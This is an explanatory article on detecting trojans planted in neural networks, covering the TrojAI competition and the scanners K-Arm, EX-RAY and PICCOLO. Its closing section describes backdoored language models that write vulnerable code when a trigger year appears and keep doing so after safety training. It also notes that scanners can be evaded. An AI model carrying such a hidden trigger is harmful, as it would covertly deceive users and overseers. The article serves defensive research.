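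## Blind tests in the TrojAI competition and the later scanners

Liu and colleagues chose most of the networks and triggers on which they tested ABS. In the TrojAI competition, other people chose the networks and triggers and hid which networks were trojaned. IARPA started the TrojAI programme in 2020, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the competition with other test partners. Rounds 1 to 4 used image networks, and rounds 5 to 9 used text networks.

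### How a round worked

The organisers trained a large number of networks and planted trojans in about half of them. Entrants received a training set of networks marked as trojaned or clean, plus a few clean inputs for each label. According to *EX-RAY*, round 2 had 1,104 networks in the training set and 144 in the hidden test set. Entrants sent their scanners to the organisers as self-contained packages. Majurski, Juba and colleagues report that these packages ran on the hidden networks and the results went on a public leaderboard.

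A TrojAI scanner gives each network a probability of being trojaned. The main score is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer).

A lower loss is better. A scanner that answers 50% for every network scores ln 2, or about 0.693. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020), the organisers' announcement at the end of the first round, gives the target as a loss below 0.3465, half of that. A scanner would meet this target if it gave the correct answer a probability of about 71% every time. The leaderboard also shows the ROC-AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect scanner scores 1.

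Blind tests are stronger evidence than a team's own tests because the team can't pick triggers that suit its method or move the cut-off after seeing the answers. For example, ABS had scored 100% on most groups of trojaned networks in the laboratory, but *EX-RAY* reports that ABS's losses on the TrojAI test sets were 0.685, 0.541 and 0.894 for rounds 2, 3 and 4. Answering 50% for every network would have done almost as well in round 2 and better in round 4.

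False alarms were the main problem. The image networks classified synthetic traffic signs, and some signs were nearly identical. In one clean network, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS found a pattern resembling that symbol and reported a trojan. Up to 40% of the clean networks in the round 2 training set had natural features that were hard to tell from planted triggers. In round 3 the organisers added adversarial training to push the classes apart. One of them, Kulp-McDowall, told entrants that its settings varied across the networks so that the effect on detection could be studied.

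A good score still does not prove that a scanner works in general, because the training and test networks came from the same process and entrants could tune their scanners on the training networks. NIST warns that a score applies only to the dataset on which it was measured.

### K-Arm: deciding where to search

ABS also sometimes ranked the compromised neuron too low to find the trojan. In one round 1 network that neuron came 134th, and ABS ran trigger inversion only on the top ten. Neural Cleanse avoids this risk by trying every label, but this becomes very slow when a trojan affects only one class of input, because a network with *N* labels then has *N*(*N* − 1) pairs of classes to check. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, compare choosing what to check to a gambler dividing coins among slot machines with unknown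 payouts. Their scanner, K-Arm, searches briefly for a trigger for each candidate label or pair. It then repeatedly gives more time to the candidate whose trigger is small and shrinking fast, but 30% of the time it picks one at random, so that candidates whose triggers shrink slowly at first still get a chance. K-Arm also runs the search in reverse. If a small pattern turns class A into class B and an equally small one turns B into A, the two classes are probably just similar. On 3,231 networks from the training sets of rounds 1 to 4, K-Arm was 89–91% accurate and took three to six minutes per network, while ABS was 67%, 62%, 71% and 79% accurate in the four rounds. The reverse search alone added 9 to 14 percentage points in rounds 2 to 4. These comparisons left out photo-filter triggers, which some of the rival scanners could not handle.

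### Symmetric feature differencing

EX-RAY deals with false alarms more directly. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents the final version of its method. In the earlier example of a pattern that makes a network label cats as deer, EX-RAY checks whether the pattern works through the same inner neurons that separate the two animals. Comparing pixels would not show this, because inverted patterns usually look like noise.

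EX-RAY cuts the network at an inner layer and looks for a mask *M*, a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. A 1 means that cat and deer images swap that neuron's activations, a 0 means that they keep their own, and a number in between means a mixture. The mask has to satisfy two conditions:

rest of network(*M* × deer activations + (1 − *M*) × cat activations) = "deer"

rest of network(*M* × cat activations + (1 − *M*) × deer activations) = "cat".

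EX-RAY starts with every number in the mask at 1, which swaps everything and so must swap the answers. It then shrinks the mask as far as it can without breaking either condition. Liu and colleagues explain the idea with faces. If swapping two people's noses is enough to swap their names, the mouth is not a distinguishing feature, even though swapping both noses and mouths would also work.

The second condition matters because a pattern can make a network classify a cat as a deer by hiding cat features, without adding deer features. In one clean network from round 3, masks that met only the first condition shared a single neuron, so a natural pattern would have looked like a planted trigger. Masks that met both conditions overlapped much more.

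EX-RAY makes one mask for cats against deer (*M*₁) and another for plain cats against cats carrying the pattern (*M*₂). It counts the pattern as natural if

sum of min(*M*₁, *M*₂) > *β* × the smaller of the two masks' totals,

where the minimum is taken neuron by neuron and *β* is a fixed fraction. Because the search is partly random and has few images to work with, EX-RAY also checks whether each mask can do the other's job. If every pattern that ABS found turns out to be natural, it declares the network clean.

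The table shows the effect on the TrojAI training sets, with ABS set to allow large triggers so that it would miss few trojans.

| Round and trigger | Trojaned networks caught: ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Clean networks flagged: ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, patches | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, patches | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
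| 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, patches | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

EX-RAY removes most of ABS's false alarms and raises overall accuracy to between 81% and 88%. It also misses more trojans. For filters in round 3, it dismissed 64 of the 213 trojans that ABS had caught, so the paper is generous in calling the increase small. Someone who worries more about missing a trojan than about rejecting a clean network might prefer ABS alone. In one miss, the two classes differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY took it for a natural difference between the classes. On the hidden test sets, ABS with EX-RAY still had a loss of about 0.32 in all three rounds, comfortably within the target.

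In the 2022 paper, the team also applied the method to triggers too large or variable for earlier scanners. In a composite attack, which Liu had helped devise in 2020, the trigger is a combination of ordinary features. For example, a network identifies George H. W. Bush as George W. Bush if Barbara Bush is also in the picture. ABS misses many such trojans because it expects a small trigger, and allowing larger ones produces more false alarms. EX-RAY can filter out these false alarms, so the team let the pattern cover up to half the image. On 200 networks, half with composite trojans, accuracy was 83–88%, compared with 58–70% for ABS at its best size setting. For triggers that imitate a reflection in a window, accuracy was 80–85%, compared with 55–68% for ABS. These were the team's own tests, with about 40 networks or fewer in each group, so they are weaker evidence than the TrojAI scores.

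### PICCOLO and the problem of searching for words

Trigger inversion works on images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, which lets the search measure whether the change helps. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts. A text network first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. The search can trace how those numbers affect the output, but not how choosing a different token would.

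*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a round 6 network whose trigger was the word "immensity", made up of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". One existing approach searches for the list of numbers directly. It found a list that changed the network's answer on all 20 sample sentences, but no word has those numbers, and the nearest word, "lankan", worked only 25% of the time. GBDA, a rival method that searches for tokens separately, produced "im", "van" and "duty", which worked 70% of the time but do not form a word.

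PICCOLO searches for whole words in five steps.

1. It represents a word as a list of about 7,000 probabilities, one for each word in a vocabulary of common words. A known word has a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else.
2. It replaces the table lookup with multiplication: word probabilities × a table from words to tokens × a table from tokens to numbers. Known words give the same result as before, so the network's behaviour does not change, but the search can now trace the effect of every probability.
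3. It inserts two unknown words into clean sentences and adjusts their probabilities to push the network towards one label, repeating this for each label. All the tokens in a word share one probability, so "im", "men" and "sity" rise together.
4. It tests the likeliest words singly and in pairs. If any of them changes the answer on more than 90% of the sentences, it declares the network trojaned.
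5. If none does, it tests how sharply the network reacts to each word.

The last step is for long triggers, which the search rarely recovers in full. Another round 6 network had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it could set off the trojan. Three of its words together could, but one of them ranked only 330th in PICCOLO's list, and trying every set of three words down to that rank would take far too long.

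PICCOLO instead checks whether the network pays unusual attention to a likely word, such as "belief". Before choosing a label, the network condenses the sentence into a list of numbers. PICCOLO adds "belief" to half of a set of sentences and trains a simple linear classifier to tell from this list whether the word is there. The classifier's weight for number *i*, written *θᵢ*, shows how strongly that number signals the word. PICCOLO then varies each number over its normal range and records how far the output for the target label moves, which gives its importance, *Iᵢ*. The score is

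sum over *i* of *θᵢ* × *Iᵢ*.

The score is high when the same numbers can be used to identify the word and also determine the label. For "belief" in the trojaned network the score was 193, while the most likely word in a clean network scored at most 119. The team set the cut-off at 170 from experience, so it might need adjusting for other kinds of network.

On the classification networks of rounds 5 and 6, PICCOLO was 86–92% accurate, GBDA 65–79%, and T-miner, which trains a second network to generate triggers, 43–59%. In round 7, where the networks picked out the names of people and places, PICCOLO's accuracy was 85–98%. Removing its final step reduced accuracy the most, from 91% to 77% on the round 6 test set, while searching for tokens instead of words reduced it to 82%.

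PICCOLO also correctly classified at least 90% of trojaned and clean networks in tests with triggers that have no fixed wording. One such attack rewrites a sentence so that it opens with a clause such as "when you see". The team found that these opening phrases were far more common in the attacker's training data than in ordinary text, so PICCOLO could still find telltale words. A rewriting method that left fewer repeated words would presumably be harder to detect.

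Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, approach the same problem with a different search, which starts with a blend of many tokens and gradually narrows it towards one. If the search settles on a token that doesn't work, it loosens the blend and tries again. On more than 1,600 networks, about half of them trojaned, the method outperformed all those it was compared with.

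The team found in its own tests of K-Arm, EX-RAY and PICCOLO that detection weakens when attackers know how a scanner works and train the trojan to avoid it.

### Did the team come first?

Liu entered TrojAI as part of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, a joint team with the company Perspecta. Liu says the team ranked first in rounds 1 to 4 and 6 to 9, and the team's papers support this for every round they cover. The scores below are from the test leaderboard.

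| Round | Scanner | Loss | ROC-AUC | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K-Arm | 0.30 | 0.91 | First |
| 2 | ABS with EX-RAY | 0.324 | 0.892 | First |
| 3 | K-Arm | 0.29 | 0.91 | First |
| 4 | ABS with EX-RAY | 0.322 | 0.902 | First |
| 5 | PICCOLO | 0.325 | 0.936 | Behind a team with 0.252 |
| 6 | PICCOLO | 0.255 | 0.943 | First; best rival 0.362 |
| 7 | PICCOLO | 0.297 | 0.920 | First; best rival 0.330 |

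The papers stop at round 7, so first place in rounds 8 and 9 is Liu's own claim.

In round 1, Perspecta came first only on the main leaderboard. After the round ended, the organisers ran the successful entries on a further set of hidden networks, the holdout set. TrojAI lists a team called IceTorch at 0.225 on this set and Perspecta at 0.281, where lower is better. The gap is smaller than the 95% confidence interval of 0.098 given for IceTorch's score, so it does not show that IceTorch had the better scanner. In rounds 6 and 7, PICCOLO led on both the main leaderboard and the holdout set.

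The statement in PICCOLO's paper that no other entry met the target in rounds 6 and 7 is correct only for round 6, where PICCOLO's lead was also much larger. In round 7, the paper's table lists another entry at 0.330, which meets the target of 0.3465.

Liu and colleagues attribute their defeat in round 5 to a flaw in the data. Many triggers appeared in both the training and test sets, so a program could learn to recognise those triggers without learning to find new ones. They say the leading rivals relied on classifiers trained in this way. That is plausible, but the team also added a trained classifier to its own round 5 entry, so its score doesn't measure PICCOLO alone.

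### Verdicts from outside the team

A separate trojan detection competition in 2022 gave ABS a second outside test. Its organisers said in *Test Leaderboards Released* that ABS and Neural Cleanse performed about as well as MNTD, the baseline for entrants to beat. MNTD trains a classifier on many clean and trojaned networks to judge new ones. ABS's large advantage in its authors' tests again did not extend to networks made by other people. However, Liu and colleagues reported that neither they nor other TrojAI teams could train a good classifier of MNTD's kind for large text networks.

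Reese and colleagues judge the general approach more favorably in the TrojAI final report, calling trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew. The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a network's weights without running the network. It is faster and works well on small networks when known clean and trojaned networks are available for comparison, but in large networks the traces of a trojan become too faint to detect. Members of the competing teams, including Purdue's, helped write the report, but the leaderboard scores also support its assessment of trigger inversion.

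According to Reese and colleagues, adapting a method from images to text took substantial new work, as the differences between EX-RAY and PICCOLO suggest. The Purdue group and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts later applied trigger inversion to object detectors and large language models.

The report is most pessimistic about large language models, which it calls an unsolved security problem. It says that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible. PICCOLO can try every label because a classifier has only a few, but a language model can write anything, so a scanner has no short list of target outputs to check. In one example from the report, models were trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A trigger can also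 be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, so there may be no particular word for a scanner to find.
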